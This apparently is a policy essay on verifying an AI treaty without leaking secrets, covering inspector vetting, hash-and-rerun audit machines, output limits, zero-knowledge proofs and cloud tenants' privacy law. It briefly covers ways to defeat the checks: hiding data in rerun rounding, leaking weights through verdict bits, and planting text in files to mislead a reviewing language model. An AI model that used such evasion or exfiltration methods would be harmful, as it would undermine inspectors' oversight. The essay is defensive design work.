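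The right to describe what one was not allowed to see would also work well for treaty inspectors. Suppose the inspectorate reports that a 69-day run was below the limit but that the company withheld nine days of logs. Other governments can then decide how much to trust the result without learning anything from the logs. The inspectorate should also be able to give the full report to a few cleared reviewers. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI committee, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

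Treaty inspectors are harder to punish for leaks than lawyers in a court case. The judge already has authority over the lawyers, who can lose money and perhaps their licences if they break a protective order. An inspector may be immune from lawsuits and may live in another country by the time anyone discovers the leak. The treaty therefore has to rely more on choosing the right people and on making their later income depend on keeping the secrets.

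### Nationality and the right to refuse an inspector

An inspector may have loyalties that an invited evaluator does not. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched for weapons in Iraq in the 1990s, borrowed many of its inspectors from governments. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that American intelligence officers had served undercover on its teams. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM later that year, it required the new body's staff to be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government.

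OPCW staff have a similar duty and may not pass on what they learn about one state to any other state, organisation or person outside the secretariat. Managers reviewing their performance must specifically assess how well staff have protected confidential information. Such rules help honest inspectors resist pressure from home, but do little to stop a spy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, whom the accused state should normally accept. An AI treaty could allow the observer but bar them from the room where the team reads code. Excluding nationals would rule out a larger share of qualified inspectors for AI than for chemicals, because so many of the people who understand frontier models are American or Chinese. It would also give only limited protection, since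 an inspector from a neutral country could still take a bribe or plan to join a competitor.

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. Unless Congress writes an exception for inspectors, an American company could break the law by complying with the treaty.

States can also object to individuals. Under the Convention, the secretariat must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. The secretariat also proposes inspectors' names in advance, and a state that objects in time can keep an inspector off its territory. Once the secretariat has announced a visit, the state can't remove anyone on the team. A company could use the notice period to tell its government about an inspector's former employers, shareholdings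 or job offers.

An unlimited right of refusal would be easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, who made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country and included experts on enrichment. The law allowed this, but the IAEA condemned it. If an AI inspectorate had 40 inspectors and only eight could interpret the records of a large training run, a state could refuse those eight and still accept 80% of the inspectors. The remaining 32 could do little more than count chips. The treaty should cap refusals within each speciality as well as overall. The MIRI draft would need such a cap even more, because it requires both the accusing and the accused state to approve the inspectors, so either could block an expert.

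### Hiring experts and keeping them out of the industry

Pay would probably make inspectors hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, an inspector on $130,000 a year could earn at least $500,000 as a senior engineer at a frontier developer. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. With a similar limit at an AI inspectorate, about a seventh of the staff would enter the job market every year, remembering several companies' methods.

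A cooling-off period stops former inspectors from taking certain jobs for a time. It helps because secrecy agreements are hard to enforce when nobody can easily tell whether an engineer's good idea came from experience or from a competitor's log. American law bars senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they have recently examined. That rule is meant to keep examiners from going easy on a future employer. To protect trade secrets, the bar would have to cover the inspected company's competitors, which are more likely to want what the inspector knows.

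A six-month bar would probably be too short, because methods keep their value for longer than weights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI development at six to 24 months, so a two-year bar would cover at least one full cycle. A five-year bar would be safer, but it would deter almost anyone with a career in AI from becoming an inspector.

Even a two-year bar is a lot to ask. Someone who gave up a job paying $500,000 a year and earned $130,000 a year elsewhere would lose $740,000 over the two years, more than five years of an inspector's pay. The inspectorate could make up the loss by paying former inspectors during the bar. The table assumes 100 inspectors who each serve seven years, leave at an even rate and receive $500,000 a year during the bar.

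| Length of bar | Former inspectors waiting at any time | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | $3.6 million |
| 2 years | 29 | $14.3 million |
| 5 years | 71 | $35.7 million |

Paying the 100 serving inspectors would cost $13 million at the top of the existing salary range, and a paid two-year bar would roughly double that. This is still cheap compared with what a training method can be worth. Letting only 20 of the 100 see methods would cut the cost of the bar to about $2.9 million. The payments would work as deferred salary, and the inspectorate could stop paying anyone who leaked.

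The bar would need the force of law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so the United States would need a federal statute. China allows such contracts for up to two years if the employer pays compensation, and a two-year paid bar would fit that practice.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so people would also have to wait between leaving a company and auditing one. This keeps an engineer from inspecting a former employer's competitor while still influenced by old grudges or friendships. But after two years away from the industry, an engineer might no longer know how the newest models are trained. A shorter wait before auditing, combined with a permanent ban on inspecting a former employer, would preserve more expertise.

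A company can also buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A company could not buy an intergovernmental inspectorate, but it might be able to buy a private firm that the inspectorate hired for specialist work. There is also no settled way to fund voluntary evaluators. Anthropic funds the consultancy Accenture's work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better in the long run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

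### Model terms for an AI clean team

These terms are for the few people who see material that a machine cannot check by itself. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. The inspectorate picks up to six people for each site from a standing pool. At least two of them examine any secret together.
2. Members hold no shares in AI companies and have not worked for one in the past year. They never inspect a former employer.
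3. States receive the names in the pool 30 days before anyone gets clearance. They may refuse up to a quarter of the people in each speciality, but nobody after the inspectorate has announced a visit.
4. Members do not discuss the site with other inspectorate staff. Nobody who has seen one developer's methods sees a direct competitor's within two years.
5. The team reads files on site, on a computer without a network connection. Phones and cameras stay outside, and notes stay in a locked store.
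6. The site keeps two sealed copies of the team's programs, searches and results. Neither side changes the computer unless the other is present.
7. Any employee may approach the team without telling the company. The team checks what it hears against records before relying on it.
8. Only answers to the agreed questions leave the room. A technically qualified reviewer from outside the team first checks what readers could work out by combining them with public facts.
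9. The company has five working days to request redactions. It cannot remove or delay a finding that it broke the rules.
10. The report states what the company withheld or removed, and how much that weakens the conclusion.
11. Members stay out of AI development for two years after leaving, on pay that reflects what they could have earned. Their duty to keep a method secret lasts for as long as the method is secret.
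12. A member who leaks loses clearance and any remaining pay, and the head of the inspectorate must decide within 30 days whether to lift that person's immunity.

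## Examining weights and code without letting copies leave

For weights, logs and most code, an audit machine can replace the clean team and report only whether the files match what the company declared. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a detailed design for such a machine. The paper is a working draft from MIRI that invites engineers and diplomats to find its mistakes.

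### One check from start to finish

The check relies on hashes, the digital fingerprints that the company could also use for its daily job lists. A standard formula turns a file into a hash, which is often only 32 bytes long. Changing a single number in the 2 terabytes of weights would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. A company that sends inspectors a hash therefore commits itself to one version of a file without showing it.

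The hypothetical training run lasts 6 million seconds, or 100,000 minutes. Suppose the company logs each minute as a separate job. One check would go as follows:

1. During training, the company hashes each minute's code and data, and the state of the model at the start and end of the minute. It sends the hashes to the inspectorate immediately and keeps the files.
2. Some time later, inspectors pick a minute at random.
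3. The company loads the files for that minute onto the audit machine, which has no connection to any outside network.
4. The machine hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes the inspectorate already holds. If a file is missing or its hash is wrong, the company fails the check.
5. The machine repeats that minute of training and compares the outcome with the hash of the model's state at the end.
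6. The machine reports a match or a mismatch, and the files stay where they are.

A mismatch at step 5 could mean the company lied, but it could also come from a faulty chip or a badly kept log. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like.

A match shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result. Scher and Thiergart would combine reruns with a register of chip time to show that the chips did nothing else. Together, these should leave too few unexplained hours for a violation. The check depends on knowing how fast the chips could have worked. If the developer reported 40% utilisation but could achieve 50%, the declared run would need only 40,000 of its 50,000 chips. The other 10,000 could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in the same ten weeks, which is below a threshold of 10^26 but 30 times the MIRI draft's limit.

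### How many jobs to rerun

If the audit machine had 250 chips like the developer's, it would take 200 minutes to repeat one minute of the original run. Repeating the whole run would take 38 years, so inspectors have to rely on samples. If a share *p* of the log entries is false, the chance that *n* random reruns include at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| False entries in the log | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time on the audit machine |
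|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 days |
| 5% | 59 | 8 days |
| 1% | 299 | 42 days |

The number of reruns inspectors need depends on how much cheating they want to rule out, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. For governments that care only about large hidden runs, a few dozen reruns can be enough.

The company must also supply the model's state at the start of each chosen minute. Storing 100,000 copies would be impractical, but the company could save one every hour and recreate the others by repeating part of that hour on its own chips. The original hash would show whether it had recreated the right state. Recreating the states for 29 samples would occupy the chips for about 15 hours, less than 1% of the length of the run.

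Answers to users are much quicker to repeat than training, so inspectors can check far more of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreported 0.1% of its records.

Reruns work best if they reproduce the original exactly. AI chips round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To make an exact rerun possible, the company has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Otherwise inspectors must accept near matches, and someone could hide data in the small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) offers a way to limit how much data can be hidden.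 Even with that limit, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 fully occupied chips could leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days in the worst case. Exact reruns therefore also protect the company against thieves. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has published software for exact reruns that apparently reduces speed only slightly.

### What each side inspects before trusting the machine

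The company needs to know that the machine sends out only the verdict, and inspectors need to know that it runs the approved program on the real files and that nobody has altered it since their last visit. A single computer is unlikely to satisfy both. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

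Cankaya's solution is to use three small clusters, one trusted by the company's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each receives the same files and does the same work, and no verdict leaves unless all three agree. The two sides then have to inspect only the simple parts that connect the clusters:

- **Fibre splitters**, pieces of fused glass that give each side a copy of every signal. Either side can examine one under a microscope.
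- **One-way links**, which carry the inspectors' requests in but no data out.
- **The outgoing line**, where the company's equipment re-sends each verdict on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can hide a message in the timing or the light. The inspectors get a copy of what it sends, to check that the company hasn't changed the verdict.
- **The room**, including its walls, power supply, cables and seals.

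The inspectors' cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy arithmetic, even if nobody has vetted them. A small, simple controller would give those chips the inputs but not the result the company claimed, so a tampered chip couldn't return the expected answer without computing it.

CIVET, a system for examining nuclear warheads, is a precedent. It analysed radiation readings on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and gave inspectors only a pass or fail result. Rerunning AI training takes much more complicated equipment. Three clusters of 250 chips would also add 1.5% to the developer's 50,000 chips. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

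The company will object mainly that the inspectors' cluster holds its weights during the check. It has to rely on the locked room and the outgoing line to keep them there. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious, but also that a few racks can be guarded much more strictly than an entire data centre.

### Wiping the machine or keeping it

After a match, both sides will want to clear the files from the machine. To prove the files are gone, they can fill the machine's memory with data that only the checker can predict, then ask for random pieces back. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it has no room left for anything else.

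Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tested this method on Nvidia H200 chips. The engineering firm estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, and that wiping the tray's disks as well could take more than 24 hours. A machine without its own disks would therefore be much quicker to clear.

Some memory has to keep the wiping software. Amodo Design thinks it can reduce this to less than a gigabyte, about a thousandth of the space the weights need at one byte per parameter. But a gigabyte could hold a two-kilobyte list of training settings half a million times, so the inspectors should never take their cluster home, even after a wipe. It can stay in the room under both sides' seals, and the two sides can destroy its memory together when they replace it. After a mismatch, they should seal the machine without wiping it, because the files are evidence.

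### What an output limit protects

In a compact format of one byte per parameter, the hypothetical model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the audit machine may send out 1 megabyte a day, someone who filled every report with stolen weights would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to get the whole file out.

A thief could compress the file before sending it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies that risk, but still ranks upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Even a file compressed to a hundredth of its size would take 27 years to upload at this rate.

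The two-kilobyte list of training settings would fit into the first day's report 500 times. Output limits therefore protect weights far better than methods.

To protect methods, the two sides need a much tighter limit. If each check releases only one bit, indicating a match or mismatch, leaking the list would take 16,000 checks, or more than four years at ten checks a day. But some secrets, such as whether a developer uses a particular technique, are only one bit long.

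The report should therefore be restricted in content as well as length. It should contain only the number of the job that inspectors chose and a verdict that the company's own cluster has confirmed, so the inspectors' cluster cannot substitute another message. That cluster could still be programmed to fail, and Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault could reveal one bit. The two sides should agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

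### Who approves the test code

Engineers from both sides have to read the test program before it runs on secret files. The company's engineers look for anything that would make the verdict depend on more than compliance. The inspectors' engineers check that it tests the right thing and that the company can't easily fool it. Both sides should then build the program from its source code. If they get identical copies, a matching hash for the installed program shows it is the one they reviewed.

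The company's training code also runs on the machine, and inspectors don't normally need to read it for a rerun. But Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved research problem, so inspectors may want some assurance about code they cannot see.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise in which each side blacks out the secret parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only basic functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google could not rewrite its software this way in time for the paper's pilot. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code, but a rival government probably wouldn't. The paper also found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle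 than computing power, so negotiators should start the review long before the first inspection.

A rerun cannot show whether the code uses a banned training method. Scher proposes an AI code review, which the two sides could carry out using *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol Cankaya describes. A language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. Text planted in the files might mislead the model, so inspectors shouldn't treat its answers as proof.

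### When monitoring equipment becomes a way in

A log is useful only if it is complete, so Cankaya and colleagues propose catching undeclared work with a device on every data line between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all traffic and send the inspectorate only the hashes. It might have access to unencrypted traffic, including prompts and files, so a company could reasonably fear that the device was a foreign government's wiretap.

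The design limits this risk by giving the company a copy of everything the device sends. The company can recalculate each hash from its own records and would notice any extra data. Cankaya prefers devices with fixed circuits, which an intruder cannot reprogram. The company could also have the right to remove any device without warning and take it apart, provided the inspectorate has a tested spare ready.

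Neither measure removes the risk from people. Technicians who install and repair the devices will work close to the company's most sensitive cables, so they need the same vetting and escorts as inspectors.

The company also has to store the data behind the hashes for as long as inspectors may ask for it. This creates a large archive of prompts, logs and model files that the company might otherwise have deleted. A short storage period would make the archive less attractive to thieves but give inspectors less time to investigate.

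### Where to run the check

**The company's own site** exposes the files least, because they never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya prefers it for that reason. But inspectors have to trust a room inside a building that the suspected party controls. Every large site also needs such a room, and each one is another place where secrets could leak.

**A jointly guarded cluster** could serve many sites, so the two sides could afford to protect it better. But companies would have to send their weights and training records there. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a 2026 workshop saw this transfer as a key challenge. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

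The **neutral data centre** that Harack and colleagues propose would keep the equipment out of both rivals' territory, but it has the same transfer problem. A break-in there could expose several companies' secrets at once, and both states would depend on the host country to secure the site and admit inspectors.

The on-site room is the best choice for the hypothetical developer, which has 50,000 chips in one building. A shared cluster makes more sense for a company whose chips are spread across dozens of small sites.

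### Alternatives to rerunning

Confidential computing processes data inside a protected area of a chip, which encrypts what it holds in memory. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, so outsiders can confirm which program will handle their files. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for confidential computing.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that software in a protected area can still send data out, so somebody has to check what the program does as well as confirm which program is running. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

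Inspectors who use confidential computing should also guard the room where the check runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that makers of this technology have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Researchers at KU Leuven showed that the memory protection on Intel and AMD servers can fail against someone with physical access, which a company hosting the check would have. Companies would also have work to do, since *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major vendors offered confidential computing through the interfaces their customers use to run models.

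A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. Inspectors could check the proof in seconds or less without needing a computer that holds the weights, but producing it takes a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

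In zkLLM's measurements, proving time rises roughly with the square root of model size. The hypothetical model is 77 times larger than the one that took 803 seconds, so one proof would take 803 × √77 seconds, or about two hours. A hundred chips could then produce around 1,200 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of that day's answers broke the rules. A company with 50,000 chips could spare a hundred, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the models zkLLM tested.

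Training is harder to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needed 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step of a method that adjusts only a small part of a model, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles much larger models by proving a single evaluation of the finished model instead of every training step, but this would not show inspectors how much computing the training used. Faster hardware may eventually help, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 designs and found machine-learning tests for only three, all on convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images.

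Standard zero-knowledge proof systems hide a model's weights but make its architecture public, because the proof has to specify the calculation. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture too, but so far only for convolutional networks.

| Tool | What a pass shows | Who could still learn secrets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning samples | The declared files produce the declared result | Anyone who gets data out of the guarded room | Four days on 250 chips for 29 minutes of the hypothetical run |
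| Confidential computing | A genuine chip ran the approved program | The chip's maker, or someone who tampers with the hardware | Under 5% extra computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A specified calculation gave the stated result | Anyone who reads the architecture in the proof | About two hours of one chip's time for each answer |

Rerunning is the best basis for a treaty signed soon, because it works on existing chips and can cover training. Confidential computing could add protection inside the audit machine. Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace rerunning for checking individual answers, if the architecture is public or the developer doesn't mind revealing it.

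### What the pilots have tested

Trask and colleagues reported the most relevant pilot in November 2026. They loaded the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a protected Nvidia H100 chip, together with secret test prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. AVERI got the results without receiving the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

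This pilot shows that two organisations can test a commercial model while each keeps its own material secret. It is weaker evidence that the method would work under a treaty, because the evaluators still had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud service and signed the statement about which software was running. The test also used a single chip, and Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the method to the large clusters that frontier models need.

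Other projects have tested separate parts of the process. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working prototype that hashes data and models during training so that others can check them later, but it handles only tables and images. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their device for data lines, and they expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration. The simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000.

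Larger trials have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from mid-2026, describes a pilot that combines network monitoring with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing monitoring equipment on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who control the test plan and publish both failures and successes. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the 18-month project, whose targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting chips moved without permission. Those results would help inspectors count chips or look for hidden work, but a company deciding whether to load its weights onto an audit machine would also want to see the attackers try to steal the weights.

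## Protecting a cloud provider's other customers

The 2,000 other tenants at the hypothetical site might include a hospital, a law firm and a film studio. They have nothing to do with the developer's training run, but inspectors can't ignore them, because someone could hide a second run among their jobs.

Some tenants rent whole servers, perhaps in their own locked cage. Others rent virtual machines, several of which may share a server while software keeps them apart. Others send prompts to a model that the provider runs, and one chip may process prompts from dozens of customers at once. Nearly all tenants share the building's power, network and storage.

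Cloud providers know more about who their customers are than about what they run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers record, based on privacy policies and interviews with six providers. They keep names, payment details and the hours each customer uses each type of hardware. They monitor power use and traffic between servers, and some also record how busy each chip is. By design, they don't normally keep or look at customers' code, data or training settings. A provider could therefore tell inspectors that the hospital used 25 chips all month, but not whether it was analysing scans or training a chatbot. If the provider runs the model itself, it also handles the prompts.

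### What each kind of inspection exposes

A customer might want to protect its identity, its pattern of use or the content of its files. A bank may not want competitors to know which cloud it uses. A drug company that triples its computing in a month may reveal that a project has gone well, even if nobody reads its files.

| Inspection activity | Identity | Pattern of use | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
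| Walking the floor | Names on cages and labels | Which racks are busy or new | Open screens, and possibly electrical signals |
| Reading account records | Names, addresses and payment details | Chips and hours rented | None |
| Recording network traffic | Little, if nobody links the hashes to accounts | Times and perhaps volume of traffic | Only hashes leave, but someone must keep the full data |
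| Storing prompts | Often in the prompts themselves | Times and number of requests | Everything the user typed |
| Rerunning jobs | Account and file names | Size and length of the job | All the job's files, inside the audit machine |

Inspectors' instruments could collect information that the inspectors themselves would not see. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish AI training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover models' architectures and weights and to reconstruct users' text. A meter on a tenant's rack might therefore reveal the content of the tenant's work as well as patterns of use.

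One precaution is to make the meter less precise. The accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's method hardly changed when they kept only one measurement in 256. They did not test whether text could still be reconstructed, so the provider should have someone attempt it before it admits the meters.

Network recording creates a different problem at a rented site, where the tenants may hold the encryption keys. The design by Cankaya and colleagues relies on the data centre's operator to store the keys for any traffic that is still encrypted when it reaches the recording device, so that the audit machine can decrypt it later. Tenants who hold their own keys would have to keep them for inspectors or hand them over. The device also sends the inspectorate timestamped hashes of the traffic. If each hash covered one tenant's traffic, the inspectorate could see when that tenant was busy. The device could instead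 hash each tenant's traffic separately and send only a single hash of the combined list of hashes.

### Who gets opened in a random sample

Suppose the provider logs every job, and the audit machine reopens and reruns 0.1% of them at random. The chance that a tenant with *n* jobs has at least one opened is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

If inspectors open a random 0.1% of jobs each month, a tenant that runs 100 jobs a month has a 9.5% chance of having at least one opened, and a tenant that runs 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. If all 2,000 tenants ran 100 jobs a month, inspectors would open about 200 jobs a month, belonging to roughly 190 tenants. Over a year, each tenant would have a 70% chance of having at least one job opened.

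Customers who send prompts to a shared model could be much more exposed than tenants who run separate jobs. Baker and colleagues explain that the other prompts in a batch can affect an answer, so an exact rerun may have to repeat the whole batch. Suppose each batch holds one prompt from each of 50 customers, and inspectors choose 0.1% of prompts to rerun. For each prompt they choose, they also open the 49 others in its batch. A customer with 100 prompts in 100 different batches then has a 99.3% chance of having at least one opened, the same as a tenant with 5,000 separate jobs. If inspectors choose 0.1% of batches instead, the chance falls to 9.5%.

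Picking jobs at random is also a poor way to catch a cheat, who could log a forbidden training run as one enormous job with only a 0.1% chance of being opened. Inspectors would do better to pick random chip-hours, each of which is one chip working for an hour, and open whatever job was running. A hidden run needs about 7,900 chips to pass 10^26 operations within a year, which is 16% of the tenants' 50,000. If all those chips are busy, the chance that 20 random chip-hours include the hidden run is:

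1 − (1 − 0.158)^20 = 0.97

Splitting the run into thousands of small jobs wouldn't help the cheat, because the run would still use the same number of chip-hours. The audit machine would still have to recognise the run after opening it, and inspectors would need their own meters to check the provider's record of chip-hours. But inspectors would open at most 20 jobs instead of 200, and a tenant with 25 chips would have only a 1% chance of having its job opened.

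The table compares two tenants. The small one runs 100 jobs a month on 25 chips in one hall. The large one runs 5,000 jobs on 2,500 chips, spread evenly over the ten halls that the tenants share.

| Method | Chance of opening the small tenant's files | Chance of opening the large tenant's files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all jobs | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1% of jobs in one random hall | 6.3% | 99.3% |
| 20 random chip-hours | 1% | 64% |
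| Automated check of every tenant | Only if the check flags it | Only if the check flags it |

Sampling by hall concentrates the exposure on tenants in the hall that inspectors draw. If they draw the small tenant's hall, that tenant has a 63% chance of having a job opened, while tenants with jobs only in the other nine halls face no risk. A large tenant could cut its risk of having any job opened to about 10% by keeping all its jobs in one hall, but if inspectors drew that hall, they would open about 50 of its jobs.

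An automated check monitors every tenant's pattern of use but opens files only after an alarm. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. If a provider had 2,000 tenants and none was training a model, a single check of each would still flag about 61 of them. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce that number, unless some tenants' ordinary work consistently resembles training.

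An alarm that correctly detects training may not indicate a violation, because tenants can lawfully train small models. A tenant with 25 chips would need about 317 years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors should therefore ignore such an alarm unless the tenant uses far more chips or seems to be working with other accounts.

### Laws and contracts that stand in the way

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as a patient's scan or a user's prompt. A cloud provider generally may process a tenant's personal data only on the tenant's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A treaty would therefore need a law requiring the provider to keep the records and load them onto the audit machine. For health data, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest and include safeguards. Sending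 personal data to an inspectorate outside the EU would need a separate legal basis.

Heim and colleagues expected the GDPR to interfere less with the oversight of frontier AI, because that oversight concerns a few large companies and the GDPR protects individuals. This is reasonable for a developer's account records, but it doesn't apply when inspectors open random jobs from 2,000 tenants, including a hospital whose jobs may contain patients' personal data.

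The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. The MIRI draft gives the American and Chinese governments everything inspectors collect, and it would probably face a similar challenge if that included files belonging to a cloud provider's other customers.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where access would conflict with EU or national law. They can normally comply with a foreign order if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or the member state. Otherwise, the order must meet several conditions, including being specific and open to court review. The provider must normally tell the customer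 before complying, with an exception for law enforcement. An AI treaty could serve as the international agreement, but only for states that had joined it, and it should name the inspectorate explicitly. If Germany stayed out, an American provider whose government told it to open its Frankfurt data centre to inspectors might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

**Medical and legal secrets** have extra protection. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets a provider disclose patients' records when another law requires it, but a treaty visit that the provider had merely agreed to would not qualify. In Germany, a doctor, a lawyer or one of their IT contractors can go to prison for revealing a client's secrets without authority. Showing a law firm's file to outsiders could also end the legal privilege that keeps it out of court.

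Cloud providers commonly promise in their contracts to tell a customer about a government demand before they hand over data, unless the law forbids it. That notice would give a customer cheating on the treaty time to delete its files. National law could delay the notice, but a customer whose contract is governed by another country's law might still sue.

**Tenants from outside the treaty** raise the hardest questions. A host state can usually apply its own law to a foreign company that rents chips on its territory, even if the company's home state hasn't joined the treaty. But a foreign government's data may have more protection. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg under an agreement that protects them much like an embassy. Inspectors couldn't open these copies without Estonia's consent, which other states can't give on its behalf by signing a treaty.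 The provider should keep such data away from its AI chips.

Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based. Customers might prefer that, but other treaty members would have to trust that government as another go-between.

National laws that carry out the treaty would have to:

- require providers to keep the necessary records and load them onto the audit machine, which gives them a legal ground for doing so
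- authorise the inspectorate to receive results, but not tenants' files
- override promises of advance notice, and set a date by which the tenant must be told
- state that an inspection does not end medical confidentiality or legal privilege
- forbid officials to use what they learn about tenants for tax, immigration or criminal cases
- require a foreign government's consent before anyone opens its data

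An audit machine at the provider's own site would avoid some of these conflicts, because the files would stay in the country. But loading them onto the machine would still count as processing personal data, so the law would have to require it.

### How bank examiners visited Amazon

Banks keep customers' data in the cloud, and their regulators have already had to inspect cloud providers. In April 2019, examiners from the US Federal Reserve visited an Amazon site in Virginia. According to PYMNTS's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, an Amazon employee escorted them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not take anything away. When they later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the regulator would store them, who would see them and for how long, Banking Dive reports. The Federal Reserve later began hiring more staff to examine cloud providers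 on site, and one of its officials said more such examinations were coming, according to Central Banking's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*.

The examiners mainly wanted to know how well Amazon's systems and backups would handle failures, which they could learn without opening a bank's files. Treaty inspectors could likewise count chips or check cables without opening customers' files. But around the time of the examiners' visit, a hacker had broken into Capital One's data on Amazon's servers, and the examiners reportedly didn't know. Inspectors who look only at the provider's own systems could similarly miss a customer's forbidden training run.

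Under EU financial rules, when a bank uses a cloud service for an important function, its contract must let the bank and its regulator inspect the provider. The contract must also let the bank and the provider agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A treaty could include a similar clause, but the inspectorate would have to approve the alternative. Otherwise, a provider hiding a training run could cite its customers' privacy to avoid inspection.

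### Checking work that is not AI

Some tenants use AI chips to forecast the weather, render films or simulate molecules. The usual rerun is designed for AI jobs, so inspectors need another way to check that this work isn't disguised training. Baker and colleagues list several:

- The tenant moves the work to ordinary processors, which inspectors can ignore.
- The tenant does the same task with a neural network, so that the checks for AI work apply.
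- The two sides design a rerun for that particular type of work.
- A person or a program classifies the job from its code, its data traffic or the way the chips are connected.
- Inspectors simply look at the work, if it isn't sensitive.

A public weather service could probably show inspectors its code. A film studio could move some of its rendering to ordinary processors, though the rendering would take longer. A program that classifies jobs without displaying them is more suitable for a hospital.

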